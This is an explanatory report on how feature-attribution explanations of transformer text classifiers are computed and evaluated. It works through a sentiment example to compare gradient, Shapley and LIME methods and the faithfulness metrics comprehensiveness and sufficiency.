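# Evaluating feature-attribution explanations of transformer text classifiers: faithfulness, plausibility and complexity

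## Text classifiers, attribution scores and the three criteria

Feature-attribution methods explain an individual prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. In text classification, a model sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative reviews. The scored parts are words or pieces of words, and the scores are usually shown by shading some words more darkly than others. Developers use these explanations to find out why a model went wrong. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a wrong explanation can hide the source of the error and misdirect the repair.

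Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and these frequently disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.) Anyone relying on an attribution therefore needs a way to judge its quality. For text classifiers, researchers commonly use three criteria: faithfulness to the model, plausibility to people, and complexity, or how widely the scores spread over the text.

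### What the classifier takes in and puts out

Most of the classifiers in this literature are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They are usually small, encoder-only models such as BERT and RoBERTa. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that encoder-only models process a text in both directions at once and suit tasks that call for comprehension, whereas models such as GPT-4 generate text one token after another.

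A transformer processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model first replaces every token with an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that it learned during training. Its layers then repeatedly mix information from the other tokens into each vector, so "great" ends up with a different vector in "great nap" than in "great film". Finally, the model computes one number per class, converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, and predicts the class with the highest probability.

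The example used throughout comes from *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a paper on an open-source library for running and comparing attribution methods on transformer classifiers. The sentence is "Great movie for a great nap!" and the model is XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, fine-tuned to recognise sentiment. Most people would take the sentence as a joke at the film's expense. On that reading, the model was confident but wrong, giving Positive a probability of 0.922, Neutral 0.064 and Negative 0.014. The prediction is described as Negative in the paper's text, but the printed probabilities show that it was Positive.

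### Attribution vectors and rationales

An attribution vector lists one score for each token. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where n is the number of tokens and aᵢ is the estimated importance of token i to the prediction. Many methods produce signed scores, which are positive for tokens that pushed the model towards the class in question and negative for tokens that pushed it away. The methods in this report are post-hoc, meaning they explain a trained model without changing it.

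Attanasio and colleagues ran several methods on the example, always asking for contributions to the Positive class. Two of the resulting vectors are these, one to a row:

- Partition SHAP: "Great" 0.35, "movie" 0.12, "for" 0.05, "a" 0.06, "great" 0.35, "nap" -0.00, "!" 0.05
- Gradient: "Great" 0.12, "movie" 0.17, "for" 0.06, "a" 0.04, "great" 0.14, "nap" 0.23, "!" 0.05

Partition SHAP estimates contributions by comparing the model's outputs when different groups of tokens are present. Gradient measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in a token's embedding. The token "nap" has the highest score in the Gradient row and the lowest in the SHAP row, where it rounds to zero. The rank correlation between the two rows, calculated from the rounded scores, is exactly 0.

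A set of words is often easier to use than a list of scores. Such a set is called a rationale, and the usual way to get one is to take the k tokens with the highest scores. With k = 2, the SHAP row gives "Great" and "great" and the Gradient row gives "nap" and "movie", so the two rationales share no tokens. With k = 3, they share "movie" and the second "great". How much the methods seem to agree therefore depends on k, and the scores don't determine which k to use. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) sets k to the average length of the human-annotated rationales in the same dataset. The ferret library discards tokens with negative scores before taking the top k, because those tokens count against the prediction.

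### Telling the three criteria apart

Which row is the better explanation? That depends on what one wants from it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, regardless of what the sentence means to a human reader. The SHAP row is faithful to the extent that the 0.92 came from the two occurrences of "great", and the Gradient row to the extent that "nap" and "movie" mattered more. Attanasio and colleagues judged the SHAP row more faithful because removing its high-scoring tokens lowered the Positive probability further. They read the row as evidence of a defect in the model, in which the word "great" skews the output towards Positive regardless of context.

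Plausibility is agreement with what people consider good evidence. In this example, it depends on which label an annotator is asked to justify, because the model's prediction is wrong. An annotator justifying the sentence's actual sentiment, Negative, would probably mark "nap", the word that turns the compliment into a joke, which favours the Gradient row. But both rows explain Positive, and if asked what could lead someone to call the sentence positive, the same annotator would more likely mark "Great movie", which favours SHAP.

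Complexity depends only on how the scores are distributed across tokens, so measuring it requires neither the model nor an annotator. The top two tokens hold about 71% of the total in the SHAP row and about 49% in the Gradient row, which makes the SHAP row the simpler explanation. Low complexity alone doesn't make an explanation good, because a row with all its weight on "a" would be as simple as possible and almost certainly false.

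The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility owes much of its present form to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece often cited in later work on text classifiers. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) had already drawn a similar distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations. Shanklin and colleagues refer to the model's "behavior" instead of its reasoning, and behavior is a more modest standard that is easier to test.

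Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because its persuasiveness keeps the judge from doubting it.

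From this they derive the rule that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Nor should a test use the correct labels of the texts, because explanations have to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and correct labels bring in a view of what the model ought to have done. In the nap sentence, for example, a reader may accept the Gradient explanation because "nap" is at the top of the row and is the word the model should have relied on. Yet the 0.92 for Positive suggests that the model did not rely on it, or at least did not draw the right conclusion from it. A reader may just as easily reject a faithful explanation because it looks unreasonable. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative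 Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) relays a point by Gilpin and colleagues that an unreasonable-looking explanation may result from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and inspection cannot separate the two.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that better performance by users does not show that explanations are faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with how the model reached its output. They admit that the case is extreme, but any correlation between how good explanations look and how often the model is right would have some effect of this kind.

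Jacovi and Goldberg's other main claim is that faithfulness comes in degrees. Several papers at the time had used counterexamples to show that particular methods were not faithful, which they considered unproductive. They argued that an explanation is an approximation, so it necessarily loses information and will depart from what the model does on some inputs. They called a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for practical use. They left it to others to formalise a measure.

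An attribution vector gives each token one score, which makes sense if the tokens contribute independently of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg list this as an assumption behind such explanations, without endorsing it. Language often violates this assumption. In a movie review, "great" is praise when it comes before "movie" but part of a joke when it comes before "nap", and no single score for either word can express that dependence. Sun makes the same objection and discusses explanations that score pairs or groups of tokens instead.

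### How the criteria came about

Early work on explaining text models relied on examples. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied gradient scores to recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers, and showed heatmaps for three sentences beginning "I hate the movie". In the first, all the networks gave "hate" a high score. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's scores fell almost wholly on the second clause, although it had correctly classed the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues ran the second clause alone, the network labelled it positive, so the highlighted words could hardly have been the reason for the negative label. They concluded that gradients give only a rough approximation of each word's contribution. This was effectively a test of faithfulness, although the paper did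 not call it that and the test covered only one sentence.

Three years later, Belinkov and Glass (2018) still found in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that evaluation of such visualisations was "often limited to qualitative examples". This was also common outside language processing. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, often a few possibly cherry-picked cases that looked reasonable. Only one in five included a study with users.

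ERASER changed how explanations of text classifiers are evaluated. DeYoung and colleagues collected seven datasets in which annotators had marked the evidence for each label, put them into a common format, and proposed standard scores for plausibility and faithfulness. The plausibility scores measure how much a rationale overlaps with the marked evidence. The faithfulness scores measure how the predicted probability changes when one removes the rationale or keeps only the rationale. Their results showed that the two criteria can disagree. On film reviews, attention weights (the numbers by which a model mixes information between tokens) overlapped more with the annotators' evidence than the scores of LIME, a perturbation method, but LIME did better on faithfulness. They presented the scores as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

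Complexity comes instead from general work on explanation that was not about text. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) used the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to quantify how concentrated an attribution is on a few features. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) argued that complexity matters because people cannot process much information at once, so an explanation that uses every feature may be faithful but too difficult to understand. They treat an explanation as simplest when it rests on a single feature and most complex when it gives all features equal weight.

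By 2025, benchmarking tools for transformer classifiers combined the three criteria. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool. The three criteria are a selection from a wider set. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, and Sun treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, as a separate dimension.

### Why there is usually no ground truth

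For natural text, nobody has a list of the features that influenced the model's output, so attributions can't be compared with the tokens' true contributions, which would be the simplest test. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) note in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that "ground truth" can mean either the features that determine the correct label, which in the running example would presumably include "nap", or the features that influenced the model's output, including any it should have ignored. Human annotations bear on the correct label, so they don't provide the knowledge of the model's influences that faithfulness requires.

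XLM-RoBERTa is an open model, so anyone can inspect its weights and repeat its arithmetic, but no step of that arithmetic computes how much of the 0.92 is due to "great". Getting such a figure requires removing the word and observing how the score changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues observe that, on natural data, removing a feature usually means putting something else in its place. One could delete the first "Great" and leave "movie for a great nap!", replace it with a mask token, or set its embedding to zero. The model may respond differently to each of these inputs, and some may be so unlike its training data that the response reveals little about the original sentence. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually an ill-posed question.

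Shanklin and colleagues also find the explanations themselves ambiguous. A rationale consisting of the two occurrences of "great" could mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words alone would be enough to produce it. Either could be true without the other. If one "great" is enough for the model to predict Positive, removing either one alone changes little, but removing both might change the prediction. An attribution vector is just as ambiguous, because it can be read as a forecast of how the probability will change, as a ranking, or only as a way of selecting a few words. There is no definite claim to test until one reading is chosen. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the large number of faithfulness tests in the literature to this ambiguity, and argue that the explanation's purpose should determine which test to use.

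A feature's contribution is easier to measure in artificial data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues construct images, tables and time series from which they can remove a component cleanly, so they can calculate what it contributed to the model's output. A word cannot be removed as cleanly from an ordinary sentence, so any score for "great" depends on a decision about what the sentence would be without it.

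## How the attribution methods compute their scores

Attribution methods differ mainly in what they compare the original sentence with. Some shift one word's embedding slightly, some move the whole sentence gradually towards an empty input, and others delete words and rerun the model.

A small invented function makes the results easy to check by hand. Suppose a classifier reacts only to the two occurrences of "great" in the nap sentence, and either one alone is enough for the full Positive score. Let x₁ and x₂ equal 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, and define

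f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂).

The output is 0 without either word and 1 with one or both. At the actual sentence, (1, 1), the output has saturated, so small changes to either input leave it at 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-variable version of this function to show a weakness of plain gradients. The operation max(0, ·), known as ReLU, is a standard component of neural networks.

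### Gradient-based methods

Saliency, also known simply as the gradient method, takes the slope of the output at the sentence itself:

aᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Some versions use the absolute value. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, gives the scores for all tokens in one backward pass. On the invented function, both words score 0 because the output is flat at (1, 1). The slopes are correct, but they don't explain why the output is 1 and not 0.

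Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the corresponding input value, aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ. In a linear model with no constant term, these products add up to the output. In the running example, the products are again 0.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slopes along a straight line from an uninformative baseline input x′ to the real input x:

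aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With (0, 0) as the baseline, both inputs equal α at every point on the line. The output is 2α until α reaches ½, and 1 after that. The slope for each word is therefore 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, which averages to ½. Multiplying by 1 − 0 gives each word a score of ½. The two scores sum to 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0).

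This match between the sum of the scores and the change in output is called completeness. It holds for integrated gradients because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change between its ends. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, so the match is approximate. Five evenly spaced points (α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) give each word 0.4, for a total of 0.8, while 51 points give 0.98. A single point at the sentence itself gives gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the change in output, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum and add points if the match isn't close enough.

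DeepLIFT also uses a baseline, but it replaces the slope at each unit of the network with the change in the unit's output from its baseline value, divided by the change in its input. In the invented function, the quantity inside the ReLU goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 at the sentence, and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0. The ratio is ½, and each word scores ½ without any averaging along a path. The drawback is that the scores can depend on how a network carries out its computation. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but receive different DeepLIFT scores. Sarpong and Commey report that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients under certain conditions, which exclude networks with attention layers or skip connections, and transformers have both.

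Guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through ReLU units. It still blocks the gradient at any unit that is off at the actual input, so both words score 0 on the invented function. BERT and RoBERTa use GELU, a smoother function, instead of ReLU, so an implementation that alters only ReLU units returns the ordinary gradient for these models.

### Perturbation-based methods

Perturbation-based methods need only the model's outputs, so they also work when the weights are inaccessible. The simplest is leave-one-out:

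aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Both words score 0 on the invented function, because whichever "great" one deletes, the other keeps the output at 1.

Shapley values avoid this by testing each word in many different company. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Start from an empty text, add the words one at a time in random order, and record how much the output changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

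aᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those words arrive before i. In the invented function, whichever "great" arrives first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each arrives first in half the orders, so each scores ½.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of tokens, which means 128 texts for the seven-token nap sentence and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a 300-token review. SHAP is a family of methods for approximating these values. KernelSHAP samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression. The weights are chosen so that using every subset would give the exact Shapley values. Partition SHAP, the variant in both the ferret and EvalxNLP libraries, arranges tokens into nested groups and adds or removes whole groups. This takes far fewer model calls,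 but the results can differ from Shapley values when words in different groups interact.

LIME fits a linear regression too. It deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each shortened text, and looks for the coefficients φ that minimise

Σ π(z) · [f(text z) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢzᵢ]² + a penalty for complexity,

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is still in the text and π(z) gives more weight to texts close to the original. The coefficients are the scores. They depend on the weights, as the invented function shows. If all four versions of the text count equally and there is no penalty, each word scores ½. If the version with neither word counts a tenth as much as the others, each scores about 0.15.

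Methods for Shapley interactions, such as SHAP-IQ, also score pairs or larger groups of words. In the invented function, each "great" scores 1 on its own and the pair scores −1, because having both adds nothing over having one. The three scores still sum to 1, and the negative pair score shows that the words are redundant, which you couldn't tell from two scores of ½. The explanation is longer, however, because seven tokens form 21 pairs. Dhaini and colleagues included such a method in EvalxNLP through the open-source shapiq package.

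The table compares the methods on a text of n tokens. The last column lists the scores of the two occurrences of "great" in the invented function.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Cost | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Gradients | One forward and backward pass | 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | Gradients | One forward and backward pass | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | One forward and backward pass per point, usually 20–300 | ½, ½ |
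| DeepLIFT | Activations and a modified backward pass | About one forward and backward pass, plus a baseline pass | ½, ½ |
| Guided backpropagation | A modified backward pass | One forward and backward pass | 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out | Outputs | n + 1 forward passes | 0, 0 |
| LIME | Outputs | One forward pass per sampled text | From 0 to ½, depending on the weights |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | 2ⁿ forward passes | ½, ½ |
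| KernelSHAP, Partition SHAP | Outputs | One forward pass per text tried, within a set budget | ½, ½ |
| Shapley interactions | Outputs | Up to 2ⁿ forward passes, fewer with sampling | 1, 1 and −1 for the pair |

### Attention and methods built for transformers

Using attention weights as scores requires no extra computation because a transformer already calculates them. But BERT's base version has 144 sets of them (12 in each of 12 layers), so the user must choose which to use or how to combine them. The weights are never negative, and they are the same whichever class one wants to explain. They also cover only part of the computation, since information reaches the output by other routes. Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection in 2017 about an older type of network with attention. Later critics, whom Sarpong and Commey cite, found that very different attention weights could produce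 nearly the same prediction. Attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying their attention matrices, after averaging each with an identity matrix to account for the skip connections. It still leaves out the layers that transform each token separately.

Other methods follow the whole computation. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed, keeping the total constant. AttnLRP (2024) adds rules for the operations inside attention and needs about one backward pass. DecompX (2023) works forwards, splitting every token's vector into parts, one for each input token, and carrying the parts separately through all layers to the classifier's output. This gives each input token a signed contribution to each class.

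### Choices that change the scores

The same method can give different scores depending on several settings, including the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients gives each feature ½. With (1, 0), only x₂ differs from the baseline, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. Both results are correct because each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

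Text has no obvious baseline because there is no blank sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues used embeddings of all zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, but they acknowledged that the zero vector is not a valid input to a text model. A mask token is another option. It is a real vocabulary item, but it may be unfamiliar to a fine-tuned classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommended choosing a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the scores account for the whole prediction. But a classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so no baseline can satisfy this for every class at once.

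Perturbation methods require a similar choice about how to replace a missing word. They can insert the same filler every time or average over words that plausibly fit the rest of the sentence. When features are correlated, these two approaches give different Shapley values, and Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing dispute over which to prefer.

The next choice is whether to explain the probability of a class or its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A probability close to 1 changes little as its logit rises. At the nap sentence's Positive probability of 0.922, the probability rises by only about 0.07 per unit of its own logit (0.922 × 0.078), compared with 0.25 at a probability of one half. The choice can also change how tokens rank. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to the same generated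 tokens with different targets. The rank correlation between the prompt tokens' scores was 0.62 when the targets were logit and probability, and 0.47 when they were probability and log-probability. These figures come from a generative model and may differ for classifiers.

Gradient-based methods also have to reduce a vector to a single score for each token, because a token's gradient has as many entries as its embedding. They can take the gradient's norm (its length) or sum its entries. For a gradient of (0.3, −0.4), the norm is 0.5 and the sum is −0.1. A norm is never negative, so it measures how strongly the output reacts to a token but not in which direction. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient entry by the matching embedding entry, and summing these products gives a signed score.

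Attanasio and colleagues' scores for the nap sentence fit this pattern. The Gradient row has no negative scores, while the Gradient × Input row ranges from −0.11 for the first "Great" to 0.11 for "nap". The high Gradient score for "nap" therefore indicates that the Positive output was sensitive to the word, but not that the word raised it.

The same table has two rows for integrated gradients, one of them labelled "x Input". The formula above already includes multiplication by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the unlabelled row appears to leave that factor out. This changes the sign of the score for "movie", which is 0.10 in the unlabelled row and −0.15 in the "x Input" row. Every word in the "x Input" row has a negative score, and the scores sum to −1. That would be the largest possible fall in a probability, and no row's absolute scores add up to more than 1, so the library has probably rescaled them. If the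 scores were complete before rescaling, the baseline input must have had a higher Positive output than the sentence. The row would then explain a fall from that baseline, and anyone who read it as an explanation of the 0.922 would wrongly conclude that every word counted against Positive.

### What completeness leaves open

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score, because each score is a share of the change in output from the baseline to the input. Completeness doesn't determine how to divide that change among the features. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 3) as the input, integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat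 subjective.

Nor does completeness ensure that a score predicts what happens when an input changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in *PNAS* in 2024, proved this for a broad class of cases. They consider someone who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature varies within a small interval around its current value, for instance whether it rises or falls. Their main theorem has these conditions:

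- The method is complete, and it is also linear: if a model is just a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The feature varies continuously, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the interval.
- The model could be any member of a class flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

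Under these conditions, no rule for inferring the behaviour from the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. For example, with a single feature, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(x′), which depends only on the values of f at x and x′. The function can rise, fall or stay flat around x without changing those two values, so the score can't be used to tell which it does.

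The theorem limits what one can infer from the scores of SHAP and integrated gradients, which both satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a short list of desirable properties at once. The theorem is a worst-case result, so training may still produce models on which the scores are more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed gradient method sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all methods were near chance on images.

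They had no experiments on text, and people who explain text classifiers more often want to know the effect of deleting a word than of changing it slightly. Completeness doesn't guarantee that a word's score matches the effect of deleting it, either. In the invented function, integrated gradients gives each "great" a score of ½, yet deleting either one alone doesn't change the output.

Some questions have reliable alternatives. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in the input. For larger changes, they recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. In one example with ten features and an output that cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries were enough to detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

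*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that their result is unsurprising, because nobody should expect one number per feature to capture a very complicated function. It presents its own impossibility result for much simpler functions with only one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. The two occurrences of "great" are a small example of this problem.

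Another objection is that some attribution methods give importance to suppressor variables, which are features that have no statistical association with the correct label but still help the model. For example, if x₁ is a useful signal mixed with noise and x₂ is the noise alone, a model can recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and plain gradients among the methods that give importance to such variables. This is misleading if one takes a high score to mean that a feature is related to the label, but it describes the model accurately, because the model does use x₂.

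### What to report

With so many settings in play, the name of a method is not enough to reproduce its scores. Sarpong and Commey's survey, from July 2026, proposes a ten-item checklist. Adapted to a text classifier, it asks researchers to report:

1. The model, its training, and the exact output explained, such as the Positive logit.
2. The units scored (tokens or whole words), and any taking of absolute values, rescaling or aggregation.
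3. The baseline input.
4. What replaces a missing word.
5. The path for integrated gradients, or the way of choosing subsets for SHAP and LIME.
6. Which mathematical properties, such as completeness, the method satisfies in this setup.
7. The number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the approximation error.
8. The outcome of a sanity check, such as whether the scores change when one randomises the model's weights.
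9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. The known weaknesses that apply.

Another researcher needs items 1 to 5 and 7 to recompute the scores, and the other items help in judging them. Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. They also recommend checking the settings before concluding that two methods disagree. Scores should be expected to differ if one method explains a logit and the other a probability, or if their baselines differ.

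### When the model generates text

A classifier produces one output per text, while a generative model produces a series of tokens and adds each one to its input for the next step. Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generative models have no fixed meaning without an "attribution contract" that specifies the score explained, what stays fixed, the target output, the generation process, and which tokens may receive credit.

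Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for mistaking the first result for the second and concluding that the prompt hardly mattered.

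To measure the effect, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a model's short answers to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute score and the question received 25%. The rest went to the system prompt and to tokens that mark the chat's structure. Keeping the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The rank correlation with the original order was 0.63, and on average just over half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

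This experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The selection can switch abruptly along the path from baseline to input, and completeness failed because the slopes don't reflect these jumps. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change. Holding the selection fixed reduced the gap to 17%. The rankings from the ordinary procedure were still informative. Deleting tokens in order of their scores beat random deletion for 91% of the generated tokens, and the size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to how well the rankings did.

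## Measuring faithfulness by removing tokens

Most faithfulness tests for text classifiers assume that if an attribution correctly identifies the tokens behind a prediction, removing those tokens should change the prediction. The tester removes tokens in order of their attribution scores, runs the model on the remaining text, and records how much the output changes. This requires no annotators or access to the model's weights.

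### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the two standard measures as part of ERASER. Let f(x) be the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text x, and let R be the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R only)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both measure a fall in the probability of the same class. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only the rationale lowers the probability very little. For example, if the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.30 without the rationale and to 0.85 with only the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.62 and sufficiency is 0.07.

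Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the rationale was removed, which counts against the explanation. Negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues reported an average sufficiency of −0.154 for LIME on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

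A rationale can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the invented function, either "great" is enough for the full Positive score, so a rationale of one "great" scores 0 on both measures, which is perfect for sufficiency but poor for comprehensiveness.

Papers define comprehensiveness and sufficiency differently. Some reverse sufficiency, for example by reporting 1 minus the fall in probability, so that higher is better. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) measures the change in the probability of the true class instead of the predicted one. These classes are the same when the model is right, but differ when it makes an error, as with the nap sentence. If that sentence's true label is Negative, which had a probability of 0.014, comprehensiveness measured this way cannot exceed 0.014, however well the explanation accounts for the Positive prediction.

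### Averaging over rationale lengths

Since the scores don't determine how long a rationale should be, researchers usually try several lengths and average the results:

AOPC = average over k of [f(x) − f(x without Rₖ)]

Rₖ is the rationale at length k. The average fall is called the area over the perturbation curve because it is the area between the curve and the starting level on a plot of the output against the number of tokens removed. Sufficiency is averaged in the same way.

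Papers differ in how many tokens they remove. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. These percentages suit the film reviews in ERASER, which average 774 tokens, but the sentence pairs in e-SNLI average 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% are each less than one token. Their printed formula divides by six instead of five because it includes the case where nothing has been removed. As a result, a rationale whose removal took the probability from 1 to 0 at every percentage would score 0.83 instead of 1.

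The ferret library first drops tokens with negative scores, then uses the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the rest. If a method never gives negative scores, the last rationale is the entire text, so sufficiency at that step is 0 even if the ranking is poor. AOPC figures from the two implementations therefore can't be compared, even for the same model and text.

The result also depends on what replaces a removed token, as Sarpong and Commey warn about deletion curves in general. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) took "The beautiful images and solemn words" from a positive film review and removed the words in order of their integrated-gradients scores, once by replacing them with an unknown-word token and once by deleting them. The table shows the probability of the Positive class, in percent.

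| Words removed so far | Substituted | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| beautiful | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| beautiful, images | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7 | 88.0 |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| All except "words" | 94.8 | 94.6 |

With the same model and attribution, comprehensiveness after three words are removed is 0.27 with substitution and 0.11 with deletion. Averaged over the five steps, it is 0.10 and 0.05, respectively. In both columns, the probability recovers after the third word, even though less of the review is left at each step. What is left may be too unlike the training data for the output to mean much.

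A raw score is hard to judge without a random baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues report averages over ten random token orderings. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for the random baseline, and a sufficiency (lower is better) of 0.093, compared with 0.330. On e-SNLI, attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the random baseline of 0.487.

High comprehensiveness scores can mislead unless they are compared with the scores for removing random tokens. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations of individual reasoning steps in 120 configurations, built from ten frontier language models and six tasks. It judged them by ERASER's comprehensiveness, with a pass mark of 0.5, and separately by whether they beat random tokens. The two results differed in 44% of configurations, and in 92% of those the explanations passed only on comprehensiveness. Their scores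 were typically between 0.65 and 0.99, but random tokens scored about as high because removing almost anything degraded the output.

### The scores of the nap sentence

Attanasio and colleagues report these averages for the running example, along with a third measure, the rank correlation with leave-one-out scores:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Leave-one-out correlation (higher is better) |
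|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Gradient | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.01 | 0.53 | −0.33 |
| Integrated gradients (x Input) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Subtracting each of the first two columns from 0.92 gives the average probability of Positive in that test. The average was 0.51 without SHAP's top tokens and 0.83 with only those tokens. For Gradient, the figures were 0.58 and 0.71, so SHAP did better in both tests, though not by a wide margin on comprehensiveness.

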